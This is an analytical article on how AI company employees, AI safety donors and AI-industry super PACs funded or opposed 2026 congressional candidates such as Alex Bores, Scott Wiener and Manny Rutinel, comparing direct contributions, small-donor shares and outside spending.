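AI safety donors had a stronger case for giving before the primary than after it. Both they and party donors had reasons to want a Democrat to beat Evans, but most party donors could have been happy with either Rutinel or Bird. The Colorado Sun described the two as "aligned on nearly every political issue". AI was an exception, since Rutinel had supported the 2024 law and Bird had opposed it. Someone who gave because of AI could therefore help decide which Democrat faced Evans, and the party's own money was unlikely to do that for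 them.

Donors who helped Rutinel in the primary risked hurting the Democrats' chance of winning a seat that might decide who controlled the House. Bird had presented herself as the candidate better able to win over moderates, according to Axios' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in closely watched 8th District race*. One of her supporters told CPR News on primary night that he feared Rutinel would struggle against Evans. The November result suggests that the fear was misplaced, but donors could not have known that in the spring.

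Electing a candidate in a swing district may be worth less to AI safety donors. Voters in the 8th have replaced their representative at every election since the state created the district, so Rutinel could win the seat and lose it in 2028. Neyman attributed about half the value of electing Bores to the higher offices he might later hold. Rutinel could also reach higher office, but he would first have to keep winning close elections, and his donors might have to help pay for each one.

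A candidate in such a district also has more reason to drop unpopular positions. During the primary Rutinel backed away from banning fracking, cancelling all student debt and Medicare for All, according to The Colorado Sun. His animal welfare record had attracted some effective altruists, but it also drew attacks. On primary night Joe Gruters, the chairman of the Republican National Committee, called him a "lifelong vegan", though CPR News noted that Rutinel has said he is no longer one. This doesn't mean he will abandon his views on AI, which attracted much less attention, but donors had less assurance that he would keep them than they had with a candidate in San Francisco or Manhattan.

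### Other bill authors and other candidates

In June 2026 Axios reported that only Bores and Wiener had received more support from AI interests than Rutinel, so he seems to have ranked third in money among the bill authors who ran for Congress. Rutinel had been running for nine months when Neyman wrote that he knew of nobody else comparable to Bores and Wiener, so Neyman either did not know about him or did not consider him comparable.

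The employee lists don't rule out smaller gifts to other bill authors. Anthropic's staff had given candidates more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Even by October, the seven campaigns on Transformer's list had received only about $780,000 in total, so at least $100,000, and probably a good deal more, must have gone to candidates not on the list.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who sponsored AI legislation in Utah, ran for the state Senate rather than Congress. The $7,000 federal limit therefore did not apply to his campaign, and gifts to it do not appear in FEC reports.

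The other four campaigns on the Anthropic list belonged to candidates who had not written a state AI law:

| Candidate | Office sought or held | Anthropic donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory McMorrow | Ran for the US Senate in Michigan | 9 | $63,000 |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Ran for the US Senate in Michigan | 7 | $28,600 |
| Valerie Foushee | US representative from North Carolina | 3 | $17,500 |
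| Colin Allred | Former US representative from Texas | 2 | $14,000 |

Together they received about $123,000, less than a fifth of what the three bill authors received. These donors clearly didn't require candidates to have written a bill, but most of their money on this list went to people who had.

All nine of McMorrow's donors had given Bores the maximum, and each gave her the maximum too. Three of them also gave $7,000 to El-Sayed, her rival for the Democratic nomination. They may have liked both candidates, or wanted to be on good terms with whoever won.

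All seven candidates on the Anthropic list are Democrats. Google's list includes some Republicans, but their donors were different people. Six Google employees, most of them executives, gave a total of $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. None of the six gave to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel.

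## How much came from small donors?

Donors who gave $200 or less supplied about 4% of Wiener's money, but just over half of what Rutinel raised in the first half of 2025. They probably supplied less than a third of Bores's money, and may have supplied far less. So most of the AI company employees who gave to Rutinel did so after tens of thousands of other donors had.

### What the filings show

A candidate's committee reports contributions from individuals on two lines of its FEC reports. The "itemised" line covers donors the committee names, and the "unitemised" line gives a single sum for everyone else. The $200 threshold for itemising applies to a donor's total, so Lasher for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) names someone who gave $50 in October 2025 and whose gifts had reached $500 by the end of December.

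| | Figures up to | From small donors | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 31 March 2026 | at most about $880,000 (estimate) | at most about 31% (estimate) |
| Lasher | 31 March 2026 | about $66,000 | 3.2% |
| Wiener | 30 June 2026 | about $170,000 | 4% |
| Chan | 30 June 2026 | about $120,000 | 13% |
| Rutinel | 30 June 2025 | just over $800,000 | just over 50% |
| Bird | 30 June 2025 | about $40,000 | 9% |
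| Evans | 30 June 2025 | about $50,000 | 3% |

The dollar amounts are calculated from each candidate's total and percentage. Lasher's percentage comes from *Micah Charles Lasher*, a page on the anonymous website Campaign Finance Dashboard. It is consistent with his own filing, which showed $39,077 from small donors, or 2.8% of his money, at the end of 2025. The San Francisco percentages come from the Center for American Women and Politics at Rutgers University (CAWP, 2026). CAWP gives no cut-off date, but its total for Chan is higher than her mid-May report would support, which suggests the data run through the end of June. The Colorado figures come from Woodruff (2025), *Millions in early fundraising flows into Colorado’s 8th District race*, and are a year older.

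Chan's small-donor share was three times Wiener's, but Wiener raised more from small donors because his total was much larger. A good part of his small-donor money may have arrived in the four days after the Trans March. If half of the $127,600 he raised then came from people whose giving stayed under $200, it made up more than a third of his small-donor money.

Press coverage of Bores's fundraising focused on where his donors lived and worked, and does not seem to have included a small-donor total. The number of larger donors gives a rough ceiling for that total. According to Campaign Finance Dashboard, 1,142 people had given Bores more than $200 by the end of March, and 1,144 had given Lasher that much. Lasher's larger donors averaged about $1,750 each. At the same average, Bores's would have given just under $2 million of his $2.87 million, leaving about $880,000 for small donors.

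The true figure is probably well below that, because so many of Bores's donors gave the full $7,000. If his larger donors averaged $2,300, small donors gave less than 9% of his money.

Lasher won the primary with very little small-donor support, and two minor candidates in the same race raised more from small donors than he did. Cameron Kasky for New York's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Kasky had raised $97,448 from small donors by the end of March, 55% of Kasky's money, and had nothing left in the bank. Elkind for New York's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $77,803 from small donors by the end of 2025, 13% of Elkind's money.

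### Why 99% of contributions can be half of the money

Manny Rutinel's campaign said that more than 99% of the contributions it received in its first six weeks, in early 2025, were under $100. In that time it raised over $1 million from more than 23,000 people, with an average contribution of less than $35. The 99% figure comes from a news story quoted in the campaign's *News and press Releases*.

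Most of a campaign's contributions can be small even when they supply less than half of its money. For example, a campaign that receives 99 gifts of $35 and one of $3,500 can truthfully say that 99% of its contributions were small. But the small gifts add up to $3,465, just under half of the total.

Small donors gave just over half of the $1.6 million Rutinel had raised by the end of June 2025, according to FEC reports. His campaign's own figures don't show how much came from small donors. Raising $1 million at an average of under $35 takes at least 28,600 contributions, and the 1% that were larger gifts would number 286. Those gifts would make up less than 3% of the money if they were $100 each, but half of it if they averaged $1,750.

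That was still an unusually high share for this group of candidates, and the highest in the Colorado race. Evans, by contrast, got nearly three-quarters of his money from PACs and joint fundraising committees. Joint fundraising committees let a wealthy donor write one large cheque and divide it among many candidates.

Rutinel's share from small donors probably fell later, as people at AI companies and other large donors gave more. But even if small donors gave nothing after June 2025, the $800,000 they had already given would be 19% of the roughly $4.3 million he had raised by the primary, and about three times what he received from employees of the AI companies.

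Small donors do not necessarily live in the candidate's state. Woodruff found that many of Rutinel's contributors lived outside Colorado, while Shannon Bird raised most of her itemised money inside the state, much of it from well-known philanthropists and lobbyists. Bird's campaign later advertised that 95% of its itemised contributions came from Colorado. Excluding unitemised contributions made little difference to her figure because she had few small donors, but it would have left out half of Rutinel's early money. Breakdowns of Bores's donors by city also leave out unitemised contributions if they use the addresses in his committee's reports, which list addresses only for named donors.

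### What ActBlue's reports could add

Someone who gives a campaign $20 through ActBlue is named in ActBlue's public filings, although the campaign may leave small donors unnamed in its own. Federal rules treat ActBlue as a conduit, an organisation that passes on contributions donors have earmarked for someone else. A conduit must report every such contribution to the FEC, however small, with the donor's name and address, the amount, the date and the intended recipient.

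For Democratic candidates, those files should cover nearly all small donors. Liam Elkind's committee received $59,617 in the last quarter of 2025, of which $55,117 came through ActBlue. The other $4,500 came from two direct gifts by named donors, so all of the $34,832 that Elkind raised from small donors that quarter came through ActBlue. ActBlue also handled 88% of what Lasher raised that quarter.

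A researcher could use the files to add up each person's gifts to Bores, exclude everyone who gave more than $200, and find how much his small donors gave, when they gave, and where they lived, including how many were in Berkeley or in the district. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for any of the three races. Transformer's tracker comes closest, but it covers employees of AI companies, not small donors.

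### How the campaigns asked

Bores had at least two donation pages, with different arguments but almost the same last line. The page for AI safety donors praised his work on AI. ActBlue's *Alex Bores*, the general page, did not mention AI or the super PAC, but warned that "Trump and a handful of billionaires" controlled the government, the media and the courts, and asked readers to "chip in". On his birthday, 2 November 2025, he also asked his Instagram followers, "Chip in $35 for my 35th?", according to Wikipedia's *Alex Bores*.

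Later that month, Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores, which gave him a much better subject for fundraising appeals. A week before the primary, Bores presented the $10 million campaign against him as a test of whether politicians can put any check on AI, in *Alex Bores* (2026), an article for The Nation. The article was aimed at voters and other politicians, and it doesn't show how many people donated because of the attacks.

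It is hard to tell whether small gifts rose after the super PAC's announcement. His committee's year-end report covers October, November and December together, so its unitemised total combines gifts from his campaign launch with those made after the announcement. His overall receipts slowed sharply in early 2026, which suggests there was no lasting surge. They picked up again in April and May, possibly because small donors were reacting to the attacks, but campaigns usually raise more as an election approaches. ActBlue's files date each gift, so they could show whether small gifts rose after the announcement.

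Rutinel's appeals were about party control of the House. One ActBlue page, *Manny Rutinel*, asked readers to help "flip this seat blue", warned of an approaching deadline and told them that over 40,000 people had already donated. A second ActBlue page with the same title stressed that he took no money from corporate PACs and called his a "grassroots campaign". Rutinel told The Hill that his average donation of $32 showed that "everyday people — not billionaires" were behind him. His treasurer made much the same point in a statement carried by El Semanario (2025), after a first quarter in which he raised more than $1.1 million.

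He had many small donors, and they gave quickly. According to his campaign, he raised more than $500,000 in his first 48 hours. That was nine months before Neyman published anything about Bores, and most of those donors presumably wanted a Democrat who could beat Evans.

Some of Wiener's requests were for larger sums. In April 2026 his supporters held an LGBTQ+ community fundraiser at a home in Hayes Valley, San Francisco. ActBlue's *Scott Wiener*, the page for the event, lists a committee of hosts with a "give/get" of $1,000 each, meaning that each host promised to give that much or collect it from others. Contributions to Chakrabarti's campaign from people other than himself averaged about $28. A host could meet the $1,000 pledge by collecting $100 from each of ten friends, so an event like this can bring in small donors too. But it depends on hosts who know people with money to spare,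 and it reaches far fewer people than an online appeal.

### Why AI safety organisers asked for large gifts

Neyman's appeals were written for a small community with many well-paid members, so asking for $7,000 made sense. Forty-seven Anthropic employees gave Bores a total of $263,000. Raising that sum in $35 gifts would take about 7,500 contributions, which the AI safety community probably could not have supplied. A campaign that wants thousands of small gifts has to appeal to people who have never heard of the RAISE Act, as Bores's general page did.

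The career risk Neyman had warned of was also a reason not to make small gifts, since a small public gift could hurt a donor's chances of a federal job about as much as a large one. At his October estimate of $300 a vote, $250 would win Bores less than one vote and $7,000 about 23.

Relying on large gifts had disadvantages. Donors who had given the maximum could not give again, and half of their money was for the general election. Small gifts are easier to spend before a primary, because a contribution counts towards the next election unless the donor says otherwise. A long list of small donors would also have helped him answer the charge that he depended on rich people in California.

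Giving less did not reliably keep a donor's name out of the public record. ActBlue would have reported a $50 gift to Bores by name, as it would a $7,000 one. A donor could have avoided this by mailing a cheque to the address on Bores's general donation page and giving no more than $200 in total. At Neyman's price per vote, $200 would have won Bores about two-thirds of a vote.

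## How did direct contributions compare with super PAC spending?

Outside groups spent about $19 million to help Bores, roughly five times what his own committee raised. Outside spending for Wiener was about twice what his committee raised, and in Rutinel's primary outside spending and committee fundraising were much closer. Direct gifts from AI company employees were small compared with the outside money in all three races, although a dollar in a candidate's own account usually helps the candidate more than a dollar spent by a super PAC.

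| | Raised by the committee | Outside spending in support | Outside dollars per committee dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | $3.65m by 3 June | about $19m | 5.2 |
| Lasher | $2.62m by 3 June | about $10m | 3.8 |
| Wiener | up to about $6m by 30 September | about $12m | 2 |
| Rutinel | about $4.3m by the primary | about $5.5m | 1.3 |

The Wiener estimate is rough. Zhou and Gilman put spending from all sources to elect him at $18 million or more, and subtracting the committee's $6 million leaves about $12 million. The Rutinel figure covers television spending by groups tied to tech leaders up to six days before his primary, so it leaves out mail and any later spending.

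Bores's ratio of outside support to campaign funds rises if we count only the money he could use in the primary. He had between $2.2 million and $3.5 million for the primary, and outside support was between five and nine times that amount. Employees of five AI companies gave him about $455,000, or $1 for every $42 of outside support. Employees of those companies gave Rutinel $1 for every $21 of outside support.

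### The super PACs in Bores's race

| Super PAC | Side | Spending on the race | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | about $8m | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | about $13m | Public First and its nonprofit, Public First Action |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.9m by early June | Chris Larsen |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.58m by early June | Daniel Ziegler |
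| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | nearly $0.3m | Technology workers |
| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC | For Lasher | about $10m | Michael Bloomberg |

The Think Big total comes from City & State (2026), and the totals for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Guardrails Alliance come from Mission Local. The early June figures are from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

You Can Push Back and Dream NYC continued spending after that. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports a total of $19 million for all the groups that supported Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC and Guardrails Alliance account for about $13.3 million of it, which leaves about $5.7 million for the other two. A Politico tally quoted by City & State is about $1 million lower, which would leave them about $4.7 million. Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic,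 had pledged about $3.5 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. Ziegler and an OpenAI employee gave Dream NYC a combined $990,000. Together, the pledge and these contributions come to about $4.5 million, close to the remainder from the Politico tally.

Think Big got its money from Leading the Future, which transferred $10 million to it between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The network had raised over $125 million by May, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*. The Center has filed an FEC complaint alleging that Think Big and a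 sister group hid how they spent their money by paying through shell companies. The complaint concerns what Think Big bought and from whom, so it gives no reason to doubt the $8 million total.

Jobs and Democracy PAC's money is harder to trace. Between April and June it received $3.3 million from Public First, a super PAC whose donors are public, and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, but Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections. Public First Action also had other income. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the effort had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million.

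Headlines saying that Anthropic itself spent millions on Bores are therefore too simple. But the restriction may not have made much difference, because a group that pays for its other work with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for elections.

The two sides also spent at different times. In April, City & State (2026) reported spending of $2.4 million against Bores, $1.2 million for him and $4.3 million for Lasher from Bloomberg's super PAC. Think Big had spent $6.46 million, about four-fifths of its final total, by 8 June, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only $3.9 million by 5 June, according to its report to the FEC. It spent about $9 million in the last 18 days, two and a half times what Bores's committee had raised in more than seven months.

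### Why the published totals differ

Several news outlets added up the AI money in this race, and their totals don't match.

| Source | Published | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle News | 20 June | nearly $30m | About six super PACs |
| Campbell and Wuthmann | 23 June | more than $39m | All outside spending |
| City & State | June | about $26m | Think Big, the Anthropic-linked groups and Larsen's super PAC |
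| Rogelberg | 26 June | $27m | AI groups on both sides |
| Sledge | 29 October | $21.3m | The Leading the Future and Public First networks only |

The most recent total, $21.3 million, is the lowest because Sledge leaves out You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. It is $5.7 million less than the $27 million total, about what those three groups seem to have spent.

The "nearly $30 million" in Particle News' *Big AI Money Turns Manhattan Democratic Primary Into Industry Proxy Fight* probably combines spending by the five AI super PACs active in the race with spending by a sixth, Bloomberg's. That combined total is about right for three days before the vote, when Jobs and Democracy PAC was still spending heavily.

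The $39 million in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) includes Bloomberg's $10 million and "more than $20 million" from groups funded by AI executives. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million to Rogelberg's $27 million gives $37 million, so other groups can't have spent much more than $2 million.

Some reports from just before the vote give figures that are much too low. On 22 June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put spending by groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at a little over $15 million, evidently based on filings from earlier in the month.

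The best single figure for AI groups' spending on Bores's race is $27 million, about 70% of it on his side. No other race attracted nearly as much. Sledge's two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, 42% of it on Bores.

### How outside money reached Wiener

Transformer's tracker lists no AI super PAC spending on Wiener's race. Transformer reports in a footnote that Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed Wiener, but the tracker excludes this from its $2.01 million total for California. Most of the $3.5 million was the $3 million gift that Zhou reported in October.

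Abundant Future, which had attacked Chakrabarti before the primary, is not an AI group. Public First Action added money to a campaign that other people were already running for reasons that had little to do with AI. Public First Action's gift was nearly ten times the $368,350 that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given Wiener directly, but a total based only on the AI super PACs' own reports would leave it out.

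Even with the $3.5 million included, AI groups supplied less than a third of the roughly $12 million in outside support for Wiener, but nearly all of the outside support in Bores's race.

Wiener also had Families for an Affordable SF, a super PAC that could work much more closely with his campaign. It had raised more than $500,000 by the end of March and spent more than $260,000 of that supporting him, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess*. The campaign and the super PAC paid some of the same people and planned their canvassing together.

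The FEC's 2024 opinion on canvassing allowed campaigns to coordinate that work with super PACs. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told Gazetteer SF that this was the first election cycle in which campaigns had coordinated with super PACs so openly.

The opinion weakens one of the main arguments for direct contributions, that only the campaign can decide how to use them. A donor can now give $100,000 to a super PAC and still have the candidate's staff direct the canvassing it pays for. But the coordination rules still cover television, mass mail and paid online advertising, which account for most of what super PACs buy.

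### Outside spending for Rutinel

Axios put tech money in Rutinel's primary at $5.5 million, while The Information put it at "just $1 million." You Can Push Back, Larsen's super PAC, reported to the FEC in early June that it had spent $949,259 on the race, nearly all of it on two purchases of television time on the same day. That total is so close to The Information's figure that The Information may have counted only this group's spending, while Axios also counted other groups tied to tech leaders.

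Some AI money may also have reached the race in ways that are hard to see. Transformer reported that one AI safety group hid election spending by routing it through a Latino-focused PAC. A count based on super PAC names would miss such spending.

Most of the AI groups lost interest in close races after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections as of late October. Rutinel was in one of these elections, so direct contributions were a more important part of his support than of Bores's, although Rutinel had spent most of his by July.

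### What a dollar can do in each channel

A campaign can spend a direct contribution on whatever it needs most, such as field staff, a poll or a rally, and the candidate chooses the message of any advertisement it buys. A super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and outside help second. He warned that a super PAC's mistakes can hurt the candidate, who has no way to stop them.

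Candidates also pay less for television. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law requires stations to charge candidates no more than their lowest rate for the same kind of advertising time. The law doesn't cap what stations charge super PACs, which may be several times as much in a busy election season.

The candidates' discount on airtime probably mattered more in Colorado than in Manhattan. It does not apply to mail or most online advertising, and a television station in New York reaches millions of people who can't vote in the 12th District. In its early June filing, Jobs and Democracy PAC listed about $209,000 for digital advertising and $213,000 for television. You Can Push Back spent almost entirely on television for Rutinel, so his committee could have bought considerably more airtime with the same money.

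Transformer adds that super PACs spend a significant part of their money on high salaries, but gives no figure. Campaigns pay consultants too. It also argues that direct contributions attract less hostility from voters, and suggests they may prove to be AI safety's "most durable political infrastructure".

Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so Transformer has some stake in the subject. Steinhauser's group campaigns for AI safeguards. Mission Local counted employee donations separately and got similar figures, so Transformer's funding is no reason to distrust its numbers. Its judgement that these gifts may be a "secret weapon" deserves more caution, because it published no estimate of how many votes they won.

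The main argument for super PACs is scale. Replacing $19 million of outside support with direct gifts for the primary would have taken more than 5,400 people giving $3,500 each. By the end of March, only 1,142 donors had given Bores more than $200. A super PAC can also raise a large sum from a handful of people in days, and it never has to refund half of that money if the candidate loses the primary.

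By Neyman's rough rule of thumb, a super PAC's dollar is worth a quarter of an early direct one. At that rate, the $19 million in super PAC spending for Bores was worth $4.75 million in early direct gifts, which is still more than his committee raised. The $455,000 from AI company employees was worth at most $1.8 million of super PAC spending, or about a tenth of the $19 million. The true share was lower, since part of the employees' money was for the general election and some of it came late.

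### One donor's gifts through both channels

Daniel Ziegler, the Anthropic researcher, gave Bores's campaign committee $7,000, the legal maximum. He also gave Dream NYC $790,000, according to Transformer. That is about 113 times what he gave the committee, and about 226 times the $3,500 that Bores could use in the primary.

By Neyman's rule, the $790,000 was worth as much as $197,500 in early direct gifts, or 28 people each giving the maximum. Only about 28 of Ziegler's colleagues gave the maximum. The $790,000 would have helped Bores less than the $7,000 did only if a super PAC dollar were worth less than one cent of direct money.

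Each dollar does the most when given directly to the candidate, but direct gifts are capped at $7,000, so a donor with this much money has to give the rest elsewhere. Ziegler also gave $7,000 each to Wiener and three other Senate or House candidates, and $3,500 to another. Transformer lists direct gifts from Ziegler to six candidates, totaling $38,500, which is less than 5% of what Ziegler gave Dream NYC.

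The same pattern holds for Anthropic's staff as a whole. By October, its employees, including executives, had given $5.29 million to the political committees that Transformer tracks.

| Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | $4.15m | 78% |
| Candidates' committees | $0.78m | 15% |
| AnthroPAC | $0.36m | 7% |

Seven people gave all of the super PAC money. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and one member of the technical staff gave slightly more across two super PACs. The direct contributions came from a much larger group, including 65 people who gave to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel. Most of them could probably give several thousand dollars but not several hundred thousand, so direct giving was the main way they could take part.

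### AnthroPAC

Unlike a super PAC, AnthroPAC, the employee-funded committee that Anthropic announced in April 2026, may give to candidates but may accept at most $5,000 a year from each employee.

It had raised $119,019 when Transformer published its analysis in May, and $360,074 from 384 contributions by October. Dozens of employees gave the full $5,000 at once. Many others had given $2,080 in five contributions of $416, about a twelfth of $5,000, so they were presumably paying through monthly payroll deductions.

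In May, AnthroPAC had not yet chosen any candidates to support, and Transformer expected it to give to both parties. The law limited it to small contributions before November. A new PAC can give a candidate $3,500 per election, the same as an individual. The limit rises to $5,000 once the PAC has existed for six months, has more than 50 contributors and has given to at least five federal candidates. AnthroPAC could not have reached six months before October, so it could give Bores at most $3,500 for his primary. It could give Wiener and Rutinel at most $8,500 each across the primary and general elections.

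The total for the three candidates is $20,500, less than three employees could personally give a single candidate. With $360,074, AnthroPAC could give $5,000 to each of 72 members of Congress. That suits a company that wants good relations with many legislators better than it suits donors who want to elect one. AnthroPAC was also of little use to Rutinel, who told his donors that he took no money from corporate PACs.

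## How did industry opposition shape the races?

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, more than twice what his committee had raised by early June. The attacks made AI the main subject of his campaign, brought him national publicity and prompted other groups to spend more than twice that amount to help him. Wiener and Rutinel faced no comparable opposition, and by the autumn the Leading the Future network was avoiding most contested races.

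### The first target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It promised to help candidates who supported "the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who did not. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* traces this approach to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which spent about $135 million with its affiliates in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a founder of Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. One person described Fairshake's message to politicians as an offer of help if they were pro-crypto and a threat to "tear you apart" if they were not.

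Bores (2026) writes that he learned he was the network's main enemy on 16 November 2025, less than four weeks into his campaign. A caller told him the super PAC had pledged to spend "millions" against him, and three weeks later the figure became at least $10 million. Neyman had thought the network would probably oppose Bores, but guessed its budget would be about $2 million.

Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, gave their reasons in a statement to CNBC, reproduced by Newsio (2025). They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow the United States and help China win the race for AI leadership. They wanted a single national framework instead. Bores answered that he had a master's degree in computer science and nearly a decade of experience in technology. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, he said that if the industry was scared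 of being regulated by people who understood it, "they are telling on themselves."

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, welcomed the news the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

### Congress or the states

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Its opponents reply that in practice this could leave the industry with hardly any rules. The Trump administration had proposed a framework that would stop states from making their own AI laws so that Congress could write a national one, but Brown and colleagues noted in June 2026 that Congress had made little progress on that law.

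The two super PAC networks agree on more than their advertising suggests. An article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. They mainly dispute whether a federal standard should override state laws, but they partly agree on that too. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, objects to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public, so it could accept a strong national law.

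The argument about states and Congress also doesn't fully explain why the network kept attacking Bores. It had opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that Hochul signed in December 2025, a month after it named him as a target. Beating him could not undo that law, and it would not put an opponent of the law in Congress, since Lasher, the favourite, had co-sponsored it. Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too".

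### Advertisements about Palantir

The advertisements against Bores were mainly about his old job at Palantir. Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on one in December and $326,000 on another in January, according to what appears to be a City & State article copied by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The second claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at the company "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations", referring to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. That accusation could be especially damaging in a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

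Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory. The campaign told City & State that his work at Palantir had not overlapped with the ICE contract. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, but the campaign said Palantir had used that software to read large banks' loan records for the Justice Department.

Bores also accused the network of hypocrisy because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. In a statement quoted by the TV station KEYT, Bores said he had given up "millions of dollars" by leaving Palantir over its ICE contract, while the people attacking him had profited from it. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm. If so, Lonsdale's money did not pay for the advertisements, but he still funded the same network.

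*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation of more than 300 online video campaigns, found that both networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Instead, they told each party's voters what those voters wanted to hear. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs did much the same. Koltai points out that voters in both parties distrust AI, so an advertisement attacking Bores for regulating it might well have helped him.

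It is unclear who made the advertisements. Think Big spent $21.3 million on this and other races through a single Delaware company, Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article for The Intercept. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center suggested that the firms doing the work may not want their names in the reports. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC has too few commissioners to rule on the Center's complaint.

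### How AI became the main issue

When Neyman first recommended Bores, he expected Bores to say little about AI during the campaign, because few voters cared much about it. But after November, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Bores began to talk about AI constantly, and it arguably became his main issue. The New York Times and Wired both covered the billionaires' effort to stop him, Axios wrote about his AI policies, and he appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast. Neyman thought this coverage was very unusual for a House candidate.

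Many people concluded that the attacks had helped Bores. Izaguirre (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that they seemed to have raised his standing. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

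Calvin's comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Few voters know a state legislator at the start of a campaign, and Bores's support would have grown as he spent his money. In October, before any attacks, Neyman guessed that Bores would get about a quarter of the vote.

The attacks also brought in money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Chris Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. OpenAI did not donate to Leading the Future, but its president did. Public First had set up its network to counter Leading the Future, and Bores's race was the obvious place to do so. Any rise in his support after November therefore reflects several things, including free publicity, friendly outside spending and his own campaign. Their effects are hard to separate, but all three owed something to the decision to attack him.

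### The deterrence argument

By April 2026, Neyman no longer believed that Leading the Future was attacking Bores mainly to make him lose. He thought the group wanted to make an example of him. He reasoned that if it loudly attacked an underdog who then lost, it could claim credit even if it had made no difference, and other politicians would conclude that writing AI safety laws could end their careers.

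This would also explain why the network kept attacking him after the publicity began to help him. If attacks raise a candidate's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the candidate still has a 70% chance of losing, and the network can take credit for the defeat. For this reason, Neyman declined to say that Leading the Future had made a mistake.

His precedent was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California who ran for the Senate in 2024. Fairshake spent heavily against her, she lost, and in Neyman's view Congress became too frightened to regulate cryptocurrency. Later that year Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, also lost after Fairshake opposed him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the super PAC took credit almost immediately, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

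Leading the Future's public statements fit the theory. When it pledged to stop Bores, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who took a similar line, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Its campaign against Bores was unusually large. By late June, the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, about a third of it on attacking him.

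### Whether lawmakers took the warning

The best evidence that the warning worked is Neyman's secondhand account of the advice members of Congress were getting, which he heard about from unnamed friends in Washington. Bores said during the campaign that the spending would deter other lawmakers, but he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a test case. Neither named a legislator who had dropped a bill or changed a vote.

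There is more public evidence from after the primary, and most of it suggests that Leading the Future was not trying to take credit for Bores's defeat. The group did not celebrate, and its election-night statement left out Bores's name and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Calvin told Axios that the group's silence was the most revealing part of its response. One person familiar with the group's plans told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores.

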